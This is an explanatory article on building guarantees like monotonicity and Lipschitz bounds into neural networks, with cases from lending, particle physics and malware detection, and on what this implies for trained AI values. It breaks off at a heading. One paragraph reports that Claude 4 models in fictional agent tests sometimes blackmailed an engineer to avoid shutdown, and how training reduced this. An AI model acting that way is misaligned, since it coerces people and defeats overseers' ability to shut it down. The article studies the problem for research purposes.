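# Can Desired Values Be Built into a Neural Network's Architecture?

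## What it means to build a property into a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. It does not change the architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs, their order, and where the weights enter. Most of what a trained network does comes from its examples, but some architectures have a property that holds whatever the examples were. In some networks, the output never falls when a chosen input rises. Others predict the forces on a molecule so that rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces with it, and others simulate a pendulum whose energy stays constant. Researchers use such networks in credit scoring, malware detection, chemistry and physics. A newer and much less settled question is whether anyone can build in a norm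 of conduct the same way, such as treating people impartially or ignoring instructions that appear inside a document.

### A credit model that favours late payers

Wang and Gupta (2020) give a simple example from lending in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*. They fitted a model to the records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan to predict whether a customer would default, using only the customer's marital status and the number of months the customer was behind on the bills. The model predicted a lower risk for people five or six months overdue than for people two or three months overdue. A lender who based credit scores on those predictions would give some customers lower scores for paying sooner.

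Only 122 of the training examples were three or more months late, so the default rates in that range were mostly noise, and the model reproduced the noise. This model was additive, a sum of one curve per input, but neural networks, which are more complex, have the same problem. Wang and Gupta trained one on data from 19,064 law students to predict from grades and admission test scores who would pass the bar exam, and for some students a higher grade average lowered the predicted chance of passing.

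A few thousand more records of people who paid very late would probably straighten out the credit curve, but in other cases the records needed to correct a model may never appear. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) gives a small invented example. Suppose a lender separately counts payments more than 60 days late and payments 30 to 59 days late. Customers default with probability 0.3 after one long delay, 0.2 after one short delay, and 0.4 after two long delays. An additive model can fit all three figures exactly, but it then gives a customer with one delay of each kind a probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, when the true figure is 0.35. That customer can improve the score by letting the short delay run on for another month, because the model gives two long delays only 0.4. No record contradicts the model as long as nobody in the data has one delay of each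 kind, and customers who understand the scoring will avoid that combination.

(The additive model does rise with each count taken by itself. Its fault lies in how the two counts compare, and a designer who wants to exclude the fault has to think of that comparison beforehand.)

The other remedy is an architecture that cannot produce the fault. A simple example is the scoring rule risk = b + e^θ × m, where m is the number of months overdue and training sets b and θ. Because e^θ is positive for any θ, the risk always rises with m. Such a function is monotonic, meaning that it never decreases when a chosen input increases and all other inputs stay fixed. Wang and Gupta did the same with a more flexible curve, which could bend to fit the data but could not fall. Its test accuracy was 81.60%, compared with 81.55% for the unrestricted model.

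### Inductive bias, hard and soft

In Chen and Ye's example, the true function and the faulty one fit the training records equally well, so something other than the records must determine which one the system learns. Whatever makes a learning system favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias. Every learner has one, because learning without assumptions is impossible. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) gives the standard argument for this, which is that for any learning rule there is some possible world in which the rule does no better than guessing.

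An especially strong way to build in an assumption is to restrict the hypothesis class, the set of all functions an architecture can compute as its weights vary. For the formula above, the class is all rising straight lines. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) describes learning as using evidence to narrow such a class step by step. On that picture, a network with a built-in symmetry starts with some of this narrowing already done, since its class contains only functions that obey the symmetry.

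A hard constraint excludes the unwanted functions from the class, so no setting of the weights can violate it. A soft constraint only discourages those functions, through a penalty, the data or the starting point of training. Chen and Ye's method is soft. It adds to the training loss (the number that training reduces) a term that grows with the square of every wrong-way slope, which discourages such slopes but does not rule them out. General-purpose penalties against overfitting offer even less assurance, since they do not in general make a function monotonic, according to *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). In that paper's toy test, the unconstrained networks followed the noise in the last one or two data points when they were run outside the region of the data. The output of the network with the built-in constraint never decreased, even where those last points sloped downwards.

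Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls hard constraints "not only unnecessary" but "arguably undesirable". Real data may obey a symmetry only approximately, and a class that excludes every asymmetric function then excludes the true function. Wilson would rather keep a very flexible class and add a preference for some functions over others. His running example is a high-degree polynomial with larger penalties on higher-power terms. It fits a straight line when the data lie on a line and bends when they don't.

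This is persuasive advice about prediction, but a lender's rule against punishing early payment isn't a prediction. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, calls the constraint "normative rather than statistical", meaning that a model that breaks it is inadmissible, however accurate. A soft preference may bring a model very close to the rule for applicants who resemble the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule for other applicants. Whether a soft preference is enough therefore depends largely on whether the property is a guess about the world, which evidence should be able to overturn, or a requirement that the system must meet regardless of the evidence.

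### What training cannot undo

Let f_θ be the function that a network computes with weights θ. A hard constraint ensures that f_θ has some property P for every possible θ. Training and fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, only change θ, so P holds after both. Mislabelled data, a badly chosen loss or an attacker who plants examples in the training set can change which θ training returns, but none of them can remove P. A property that every function in the hypothesis class has is called a guarantee by construction.

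The proof covers the function from the stated inputs to the stated output, and it holds only while the architecture stays the same. In a system with several stages, every stage must have the property. A chain of monotonic stages is monotonic, but a single non-monotonic stage voids the proof, and no later stage can restore it. The conventional pipeline that Tan uses for comparison has such a stage. It summarises each history of debts or late payments by five numbers: the last value, the mean, the minimum, the maximum and the standard deviation. When one month's figure rises, the first four never fall, but the standard deviation can, because raising the lowest month's figure can reduce the spread. Tan let the standard deviation raise or lower the score because it helps prediction, and says that the pipeline is therefore not provably monotonic.

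### For every input, or only on average

Which properties can a proof of this kind deliver? Monotonicity is a statement about pairs of inputs: f(x, z+d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every positive d. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 to customers who are zero, one, two and three months late. If 90% of customers are on time and 10% are one month late, the average risk is 0.11. If the customers spread evenly over the four rows, the average more than doubles, to about 0.24. The order of the four numbers is the same in both cases, because it has nothing to do with how many people stand in each row. (Wang and Gupta make the same remark, that the effect of the constraint does not depend on the data distribution.)

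Accuracy is different. So is the fairness criterion of demographic parity, which asks for equal acceptance rates between groups. Both are averages over a population, and they can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those in its training data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write a group's acceptance rate as π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. For a lender, π is the share of the group who would repay, TPR the share of those repayers whom the classifier accepts, and FPR the share of non-repayers whom it accepts. Take a classifier with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.3 in both groups, and let repayment in group B drop after a local factory closes:

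| | Would repay | Accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, at training | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Group A, later | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Group B, later | 30% | 48% | 76% |

The classifier hasn't changed, but it no longer accepts the two groups at equal rates. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is almost unavoidable. A classifier can keep parity under two different sets of repayment rates only if the changes in the two groups' rates happen to be in one exact ratio, or if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, which means its decisions carry no information about who will repay.

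Some properties based on averages still hold after the shift. One example in the table is equalized odds, which requires the same TPR and FPR in every group. It holds on the assumption that repayers and non-repayers within each group look the same as before, while monotonicity holds without this assumption.

Tan's mortgage data show how both kinds of property held up under a real shift in the data. Tan trained the models on loans made up to 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009. The default rate was 1.3% for loans made in 2004 and 9.8% for those made in 2007. The conventional pipeline's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) was 0.885 on randomly held-out loans and 0.857 on the crisis loans. When Tan repeated the design on a second set of mortgages, tests that slightly raised one input at a time found no violation of monotonicity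 in any of thirty trained models.

### Why this matters for trained values

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act on the values that their developers intend. Developers usually reinforce good behaviour in training and hope that it carries over to situations outside training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats this generalisation as a central challenge of the field. Developers usually judge the result by the average rate of bad behaviour over a set of test situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a correctly specified reward still fails to produce the intended behaviour outside the training distribution.

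Anthropic had a version of the problem with its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their harmlessness training consisted of chat, and in fictional tests that gave them tools and a goal, they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of good conduct in scenarios much like the tests, which reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Transcripts that also gave ethical reasons for the good conduct reduced it to about 3%, but training on scenarios so similar to the tests did not improve results on held-out measures. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the tests and better on the held-out measures.

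Trained values do carry over to new situations, sometimes surprisingly far. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI) reports that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training data, with significant declines on three. This is an encouraging tendency, not a guarantee, and it is hard to foresee which values will shift. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how training models on single values affected 66 values. Similarity in wording between two values barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05), while similarity in the network's internal activations predicted it better (0.45). *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and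 colleagues, 2026) concludes that reward can only teach a network to weigh a norm against other gains, and that where no gain should outweigh the norm, the architecture should remove the option of violating it.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A guarantee by construction excludes some bad functions but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones training will produce. The remaining functions can still be useless. A function that gives every applicant the same score is monotonic, and it is also invariant, since its output doesn't change when the input is transformed. A physical model whose energy function is constant conserves energy perfectly, because nothing in it moves.

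Less extreme cases occur in practice. Tan added a monotonic component to the mortgage pipeline and tried two versions, both covered by the same proof of monotonicity. They differed only in what the component's memory of past debts depended on. The version that used unemployment and house prices raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.021 and 0.016 in two runs. The version that used the calendar date lowered it by 0.021 and 0.046.

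It makes sense to ask which inputs an architecture's built-in property holds for, what trade-offs it requires, and who supplies the variable it concerns.

A guarantee of monotonicity in months overdue applies only to applicants who are alike in everything else. Real customers who pay sooner usually differ in other ways too, such as in their balances, and the guarantee doesn't cover those comparisons. Tan's proofs likewise cover the history of debts and late payments but place no limit on the influence of unemployment and house prices.

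Building a property into a network narrows the set of functions it can learn. The network then needs less data to find a good function, but the set may no longer contain the right one. Sometimes accuracy doesn't fall, as in Wang and Gupta's model with two inputs. When they used all 24 inputs and constrained six, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attributed the drop to chance because training accuracy hardly changed, but it is rather large to be chance in a test set of about 6,000 customers.

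A bank's model receives months overdue as a column in a table, and people decided long before what counts as late. Someone still has to specify whether higher values are better or worse. Tan took the direction from the data, and among fifteen risk measures for American Express customers, the procedure reversed two when the customers were divided one way and four when they were divided another way. The network then guaranteed whichever direction it was given. A language model receives text, which has no column for harm or for whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it.

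## Monotonic and Lipschitz networks

*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) points out that standard training can return a non-monotonic network even when the training data are monotonic, and that checking whether a trained network is monotonic is a hard problem. For about thirty years, researchers have known a simple way to build networks that are monotonic by construction.

### Two rules for a rising output

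A standard network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To ensure that the output never falls when a chosen input rises, the designer uses only activation functions that never decrease and allows no negative weights on any path from that input to the output.

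To see why this works, suppose the chosen input rises while the others stay fixed. Every total in the first layer then rises or stays the same, because its weight on that input isn't negative. The activation function preserves this, so every number that reaches the second layer also rises or stays the same. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the output also rises or stays the same.

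Take a tiny network that scores a borrower's risk from m, the months overdue, and a, the age of the account in years. It has two neurons between input and output:

h₁ = ReLU(m − a + 2)

h₂ = ReLU(2m + a − 5)

score = 3h₁ + h₂

For a one-year-old account three months overdue, h₁ is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 and h₂ is 6 + 1 − 5 = 2, so the score is 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. The same sums for other borrowers give:

| Months overdue | Account 1 year old | 3 years old | 6 years old |
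|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The score never falls from top to bottom in any column, because the weights on m (1 and 2) and the output weights (3 and 1) are all positive. The top row can fall from 3 to 0 and then rise to 1 because the designer did not constrain the weights on the account's age, and made one negative and one positive. The output weights must still be positive, because both neurons take m as an input. If the output weight of 3 were −3, the score of a one-year-old account would drop from −3 to −6 when its owner fell a month behind.

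Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, label each input 1 if the output should rise with it, −1 if the output should fall as it rises, and 0 if the input is unconstrained. The first layer replaces each weight w with |w| for inputs labeled 1 and −|w| for inputs labeled −1, and leaves w unchanged for inputs labeled 0. All later layers use |w|. Training can change w freely because the network multiplies only by the corrected value. In another version, the unconstrained inputs first pass through a network of any kind and are then combined with the constrained ones.

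*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) used such an arrangement, with a different monotonic part, to detect disease from chest X-rays. A standard image network processed the X-ray, and a monotonic network combined its output with four entries from the patient's record, two of them constrained. Training both parts together gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the best earlier monotonic method. The guarantee covers only the two constrained entries, not anything in the image.

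Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) note in *Overestimation learning with guarantees* that the two rules are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the function 3·ReLU(m) − ReLU(m) never falls as m rises, despite its negative weight. Some researchers therefore drop the rules, train an ordinary network with a penalty on negative slopes, and use a solver to try to prove that the network is monotonic. If the proof fails, they increase the penalty and train again. According to Nolte and colleagues, this can take a prohibitive amount of computation. A successful proof also covers only one set of weights, so any further training would require a new proof.

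### Why ReLU only bends upwards

In each column of the table, every extra month adds at least as much to the score as the month before. For the one-year-old account, the increases are 3, 3 and 5. This happens because ReLU is convex, which means that its slope never decreases as its input grows. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and it stays convex after another ReLU. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) conclude in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can approximate only convex functions.

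That excludes many sensible scores. Suppose the right scores for zero, one, two and three months are 0, 10, 15 and 17, because the first missed payment is the most informative. The best convex fit by least squares is a straight line, which gives 2.1, 7.7, 13.3 and 18.9. Adding neurons doesn't improve it. Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same limitation with the curve x³, which bends downwards for negative x and upwards for positive x. Their constrained ReLU network fitted the negative half hardly any better with 32 neurons than with two.

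The traditional remedy is an S-shaped activation function such as the sigmoid, which bends both ways and levels off at both ends. A proof from 2010, which Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce, shows that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded region, with no more hidden layers than inputs. These networks are awkward to train because training changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the output. That effect is close to zero on the flat ends of a sigmoid, so learning can stall. The output also has upper and lower limits, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

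### Ways to let the curve flatten

*Monotonic Networks* (Sill, 1998) describes a network without activation functions. The network computes many rising planes (straight lines, if there is only one input) and divides them into groups. It takes the highest value in each group, which produces upward bends, and then the lowest of those results, which produces downward bends. Three groups of one line each are enough to reproduce the scores above, since min(10m, 5m + 5, 2m + 11) gives exactly 0, 10, 15 and 17.

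Sill proved that a network with enough planes can approximate any monotonic function with bounded slopes arbitrarily closely. The proof assigns a group of planes to each point on a fine grid of inputs. The group's output equals the target's value at that point but rises steeply once any input exceeds its value there. Taking the minimum across groups therefore excludes every grid point that is too low in some input, and the network outputs the target's value at a grid point just above the actual input.

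Sill tested the network by having it predict the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios. The Wall Street firm that donated the data would not disclose what the ratios meant, so Sill took the direction of each constraint from the signs of a linear model's coefficients. Ordinary networks fitted the training bonds far better but did worse on new bonds, where the squared error was 5.56 for an ordinary network with eight hidden neurons and 3.43 for the largest monotonic network. Stopping the ordinary network's training early reduced its error to 3.86, which suggests that with so few bonds the constraint helped mostly by keeping the network from fitting noise. Min-max networks were never widely adopted. Runje and Shankaranarayana call them very difficult to train, perhaps because each example adjusts only the one plane that determines the output at that point.

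Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, started from a table of values, also called a lattice. For two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest such table has four entries, one for each corner of a square, and the model blends them for points in between. Let the entry be 0.1 where both inputs are 0, 0.4 where only the first is 1, 0.2 where only the second is 1, and 0.9 where both are 1. The centre of the square then gets the average, 0.4. The blend rises with the first input as long as 0.1 ≤ 0.4 and 0.2 ≤ 0.9. So the guarantee reduces to a list of inequalities between neighbouring entries, which training has to respect. ("Calibrated" means that a learned curve rescales each input before it reaches the table.)

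Gupta and colleagues matched the best accuracy of the time on problems with up to sixteen inputs and hundreds of millions of examples. But the table doubles in size with each added input, reaching 65,536 entries at sixteen inputs. In *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (2016), Milani Fard, Canini and colleagues therefore combined many small tables, each covering a few inputs, and wrote an algorithm to choose the inputs for each. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe a layered version of these lattices as the most widely used method in practice, but say it is rigid and needs a great many parameters.

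Their own method keeps ordinary layers with non-negative weights and mixes three activation functions. Some neurons use ReLU. Others use its mirror image min(x, 0), which bends downwards, and the rest use a function that clips x to the range from −1 to 1. The mirror image alone is enough for the example:

score = 17 + 5·min(m − 1, 0) + 3·min(m − 2, 0) + 2·min(m − 3, 0)

All the weights are positive, and the scores are again 0, 10, 15 and 17. On half a million loans, the method predicted defaults with 65.3% accuracy using 177 parameters, while the best earlier method reached 65.2% with 8,502.

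The reduction in size is impressive, but such small differences in accuracy mean little, especially because the published figures average the best five of ten runs. When Sartor and colleagues retested the old design with sigmoids, it was 65.2% accurate on the loan data. It was noticeably worse than Runje and Shankaranarayana's method on only one of five data sets, a small one about the fuel consumption of cars.

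Sartor and colleagues also showed that the clipped function is unnecessary. Composing ReLU, which is flat on the left, with its mirror image, which is flat on the right, gives a ramp that is flat on both sides. With large weights, the ramp becomes a step. Any monotonic function can be built from such steps. The construction orders the training points by target value and gives each one a step that switches on only where the target should be at least that high. Each step's height is the increase from one target value to the next. This increase is never negative, so the rule about weights holds. The network needs four layers, however many inputs there are. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* had already proved that four are enough for networks made of pure step functions.

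Plain ReLU is also enough if all the weights are zero or negative. A layer with negative weights reverses the order of its inputs and the next such layer restores it, so a network with an even number of them is monotonic. The minus signs also turn every other ReLU(x) into −ReLU(−x), which rises until x reaches zero and then stays flat. For example, the function 3 − ReLU(3 − m) has the weight −1 in both layers. It rises from 0 to 3 over the first three months and then stays flat, which is impossible for a ReLU network with non-negative weights.

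### What universal approximation promises

Each of these theorems establishes that some class of networks is a universal approximator of monotonic functions. For any continuous monotonic function on a bounded region, and any margin of error, the class contains a network that stays within that margin of the function throughout the region. In principle, then, the constraint rules out only the functions that the designer meant to exclude.

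The theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but it may be large, and training may not find it. Sartor and colleagues show how training can fail in their own construction. If the weights are zero or negative, the biases start at zero and all the inputs are positive, then every ReLU in the first layer outputs zero. The network gives every customer the same score, small changes to the first layer's weights make no difference, and training stalls. The remedy is a layer whose weights can take either sign, where each weight's sign determines whether ReLU or its mirror image is used. This version had the best or joint best result on all five data sets, mostly by small margins.

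Monotonicity can also turn a finite number of checks into a guarantee for every input. Gauffriau and colleagues wanted networks that never underestimate a critical quantity, such as a vehicle's braking distance. Suppose that the true distance and the network's estimate both rise with speed. If the estimate at 50 km/h is at least the true distance at 60, the network doesn't underestimate the distance at any speed in between. At 57 km/h, for example, the estimate is no lower than at 50, and the true distance is no longer than at 60. A series of such checks covers the whole range of speeds. The method only works if the real quantity is also monotonic, and in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

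### Limiting how fast the output can change

Monotonicity fixes the direction of a change but not its size. A monotonic credit score could still jump from 5 to 95 because a balance rose by one cent. A limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input, prevents this. A function g has the Lipschitz bound K if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this is true. Such a bound can certify a decision. If a network accepts every case that scores above 0, gives one case 0.8 and has the bound 2, then no change to the input smaller than 0.4 can reverse the decision.

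Engineers usually calculate a bound layer by layer. For the small credit network, we can measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in all the inputs. One extra month changes the total in h₁ by 1 and the total in h₂ by 2, for a combined change of 3, and an extra year of account age produces a combined change of 2. The first layer therefore magnifies a change by at most a factor of 3. ReLU never magnifies a change, and the output layer, whose largest weight is 3, magnifies it by at most a factor of 3. Multiplying these factors gives a bound of 9.

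The true constant is 5, as in the step from 9 to 14 in the table. The bound is too high because it assumes that the whole change in the first layer goes through the larger output weight, when two thirds of it goes through the smaller one. Exact constants are hard to compute for large networks, so researchers generally use bounds. To enforce a bound λ on a network with D layers, they can allow each layer a factor of λ^(1/D) and scale down the weights of any layer that exceeds it.

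In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two image classifiers that were each right about 45% of the time. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When the researchers altered the images to mislead the classifiers, the one with the lower bound withstood larger alterations.

### One construction for both properties

*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* gets monotonicity out of a Lipschitz bound by adding a single term. Let g be a network whose output changes by at most λ per unit of any one input, so that its slope in each input lies between −λ and λ. Then add λ times the sum of the inputs in which the output should rise:

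f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ

In each chosen input, the slope of f is the slope of g plus λ, so it lies between 0 and 2λ and the output cannot fall as that input increases. With λ = 2, if noisy data made g fall by 1.5 per month, f would still rise by 0.5 per month. In the free inputs, the slope of f stays between −λ and λ. The weights inside g can have either sign, which avoids the problem with convex functions.

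Whether f can be flat in two chosen inputs at once depends on how distance is measured. With ordinary straight-line distance, the squares of g's slopes can add up to at most λ². f cannot be flat in both inputs, because g would need the slope −λ in each, and the squares would add up to 2λ². Measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes in the inputs limits each slope separately, as Nolte and colleagues explain, so f can be flat in both.

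ReLU is a poor choice for g. Its output doesn't change while its input is negative, so a ReLU network under a strict bound loses part of the slope it is allowed. With a bound of 1, it cannot even reproduce the function |x|. This matters because g needs its full slope wherever f should be flat. The design therefore uses GroupSort, which sorts the numbers in a layer within small groups and so passes changes on without shrinking them. GroupSort networks can approximate every function within the bound if the designer scales the weights in one particular way. Nolte and colleagues had no proof that this holds for the scaling that trained best, but they had found no function that it failed on.

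### Choosing collisions at CERN

This construction was developed for LHCb, one of the four large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. LHCb studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. Many of them fly about a centimetre before they decay, so a decay point some distance from the collision is a good sign of such a particle. Bunches of protons cross up to 30 million times a second, producing far too much data to store. Software called the trigger reduces about 4 terabytes per second to 10 gigabytes per second and discards the rest. The SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) stresses that an event rejected by mistake is lost permanently.

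Physicists train the trigger on simulated collisions, which differ somewhat from real ones, and the detector's calibration and resolution vary while it runs. A Lipschitz bound limits how much these differences can change a score. In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) tried a range of bounds and chose 1.75 for one network and 2.0 for another. These were low enough that a change within the detector's measuring precision could not alter a score much, and high enough that the networks still found most of the particles the physicists wanted.

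Monotonicity deals with particles that are rare in the training data or absent from it. In the simulations, extremely large distances between collision and decay are more common in the background than in the signal, for example because some particles hit the detector's material. An unconstrained network with two inputs learned to reject candidates as this distance grew, so it missed more of the longest-lived particles. For its training data, this gave the best average result, because few known particles of this kind live longer than about 10 picoseconds. But physicists often care more about the long-lived particles than about the size of the sample. They also can't simulate everything they might discover, and some theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that would look similar and live even longer.

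So they required the score to rise with distance and momentum, even where the data suggested otherwise. The monotonic network then detected particles almost equally well at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds. The constraint lowered the overall efficiency, the share of wanted particles that the trigger keeps, by a few per cent.

LHCb adopted the design for its current period of data collection, Run 3. The first stage of the trigger uses a small network with four inputs. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two larger networks for the second stage, one that looks for decays with two charged particles and one for decays with three. The two-particle network is monotonic in four of its nine inputs: three measures of momentum and one of displacement. On simulated decays of a type left out of its training,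 it kept more of the far-displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and did about as well on the others. SMARTHEP's review confirms that both networks are in use and reports that they perform better than the decision trees used in the previous run.

Even so, efficiency dropped at the largest distances. Delaney and colleagues explain that the constraint applies to only some of the inputs, and that the unconstrained inputs of very distant candidates can look much more like background. As with customers who pay sooner but also have different balances, the guarantee doesn't cover candidates that also differ in their unconstrained inputs. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* mentions an extreme case in which one input is always the negative of another. Neither can rise without the other falling, so requiring the output to rise with both makes no sense.

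### Bounds for language models

Researchers have put monotonic layers into Google's T5 language model, but a Lipschitz bound must cover every part of a network between input and output. Two standard parts of the transformer, the architecture most language models use, make this difficult. Attention, which combines information from different words, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, which can double the bound at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues scaled attention down and replaced the residual sum with a weighted average. They also removed the usual normalisation steps and limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step.

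At a small scale this worked well. A transformer with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. The researchers then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often they predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly:

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
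| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 is right only slightly more than half as often as the ordinary one. Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy required four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10^264.

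A bound of that size certifies nothing useful. If the model prefers one token to another by a margin of 1, the bound guarantees that preference only for input changes smaller than about 10^−264. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers close to 1 are about 10^−7 apart, so the computer cannot represent such a change, and in practice the guarantee covers only the original input.

The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far lower than this bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Multiplying worst cases overstated the constant of the two-layer credit network by a factor of 1.8, and in a deep transformer such overstatements multiply from layer to layer. Newhouse and colleagues have no proof that the constant is lower, and they suggest that progress may require a different architecture or something better than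 a single bound for all inputs.

Even a low bound might not help much with text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. Newhouse and colleagues limit the size of these numbers, but two tokens can still be up to 2 apart in the distance that the bound uses. A bound of 10 therefore allows the output to change by as much as 20 when a single token is replaced. It is also unclear whether a small change in the text should have only a small effect on the output. At LHCb, a tiny change in a measurement is usually an error that the score should ignore. But "You may now delete the files" and "You may not delete the files" differ by one letter, and an assistant should treat them as opposites.

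## Malware detection, where the guarantee is attacked

People who write malicious software (malware) try to defeat the detector, whereas the mortgage crisis changed the data given to Tan's credit models without anyone intending to defeat them. Malware writers can alter a program and retest it until the detector labels it harmless, so they choose the distribution shift. A defence that fails on one program in a million may be worthless, because malware writers are looking for that program.

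An easy way to alter a malicious program is to pad it with harmless-looking content and leave the harmful parts alone. Spammers have long padded their messages with ordinary words. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) measured how few words a spammer who knows the filter's weights must add to evade it. Seven added words got every spam message in one collection of emails past an ordinary filter, and four were enough in another collection.

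Defenders can add padded examples to the training data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that two early attempts at this for malware raised the share of harmless files flagged to as high as 85% in one and 67% in the other. Such training also covers only the kinds of padding that the defenders thought of.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* why a property that holds for every input is better suited to malware detection. Other defences typically establish that small changes cannot reverse the verdict on most programs in a test set. That result is of little use to a defender once the programs in circulation have changed, and an attacker may be able to write a new program whose verdict a small change does reverse. Monotonicity holds for every input. It also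 suits malware because attackers can easily add content to a program, while removing content may break it, and they only want to turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turned this idea into a theorem. Given a list of changes the attacker can make, P ≤ Q means that those changes can turn program P into program Q. Every program satisfies P ≤ P, since the attacker may change nothing. If P ≤ Q and Q ≤ R, then P ≤ R, since the attacker can make one set of changes after the other. Many pairs of programs have no order, because neither can become the other.

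A detector computes a list of numbers, called features, from the program, and a classifier turns the features into a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict is "malicious". Gimenez and colleagues call the detector robust if none of the attacker's changes can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

Their theorem has two conditions. The features must respect the order, so that if P ≤ Q, no feature is lower for Q than for P. The classifier must be monotonic in every feature, which non-negative weights can ensure. With φ(P) for the features of P and f for the classifier, the proof is one line:

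P ≤ Q ⇒ φ(P) ≤ φ(Q) ⇒ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(Q))

The attacker's changes can only raise the feature values, and higher feature values can only raise the score, so if P's score reaches the threshold, Q's does too. This holds however much padding the attacker adds, whereas a Lipschitz bound protects a verdict only against small changes.

Ordinary features often break the order, because adding content to a file can lower their values. Suppose 20 of the 100 characters in a file are suspicious, and the detector uses their share, 20%. If the attacker adds 100 other characters, the share falls to 10%, and a monotonic classifier lowers the score. A count of the suspicious characters would have stayed at 20. Gimenez and colleagues point out that a widely used set of several thousand malware features contains such proportions.

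Among detectors that used those standard features, an ordinary neural network detected 82.0% of the malicious programs no matter which of eight automated attacks was used, while a monotonic network detected only 71.5%. So a monotonic classifier that uses the wrong features has no guarantee and can do worse than an unconstrained one.

No attack succeeded against the monotonic network when it used 40 features that the researchers chose by hand to respect the order. But an ordinary network with the same features also withstood every attack, and it was better at ranking malicious programs above harmless ones, with an AUC of 89.9% compared with 69.0% for the monotonic network. In this test, the constraint therefore lowered the AUC by about 21 points and added only the proof, which also covers untried attacks as long as they use only the listed changes.

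### Why every robust detector is monotonic underneath

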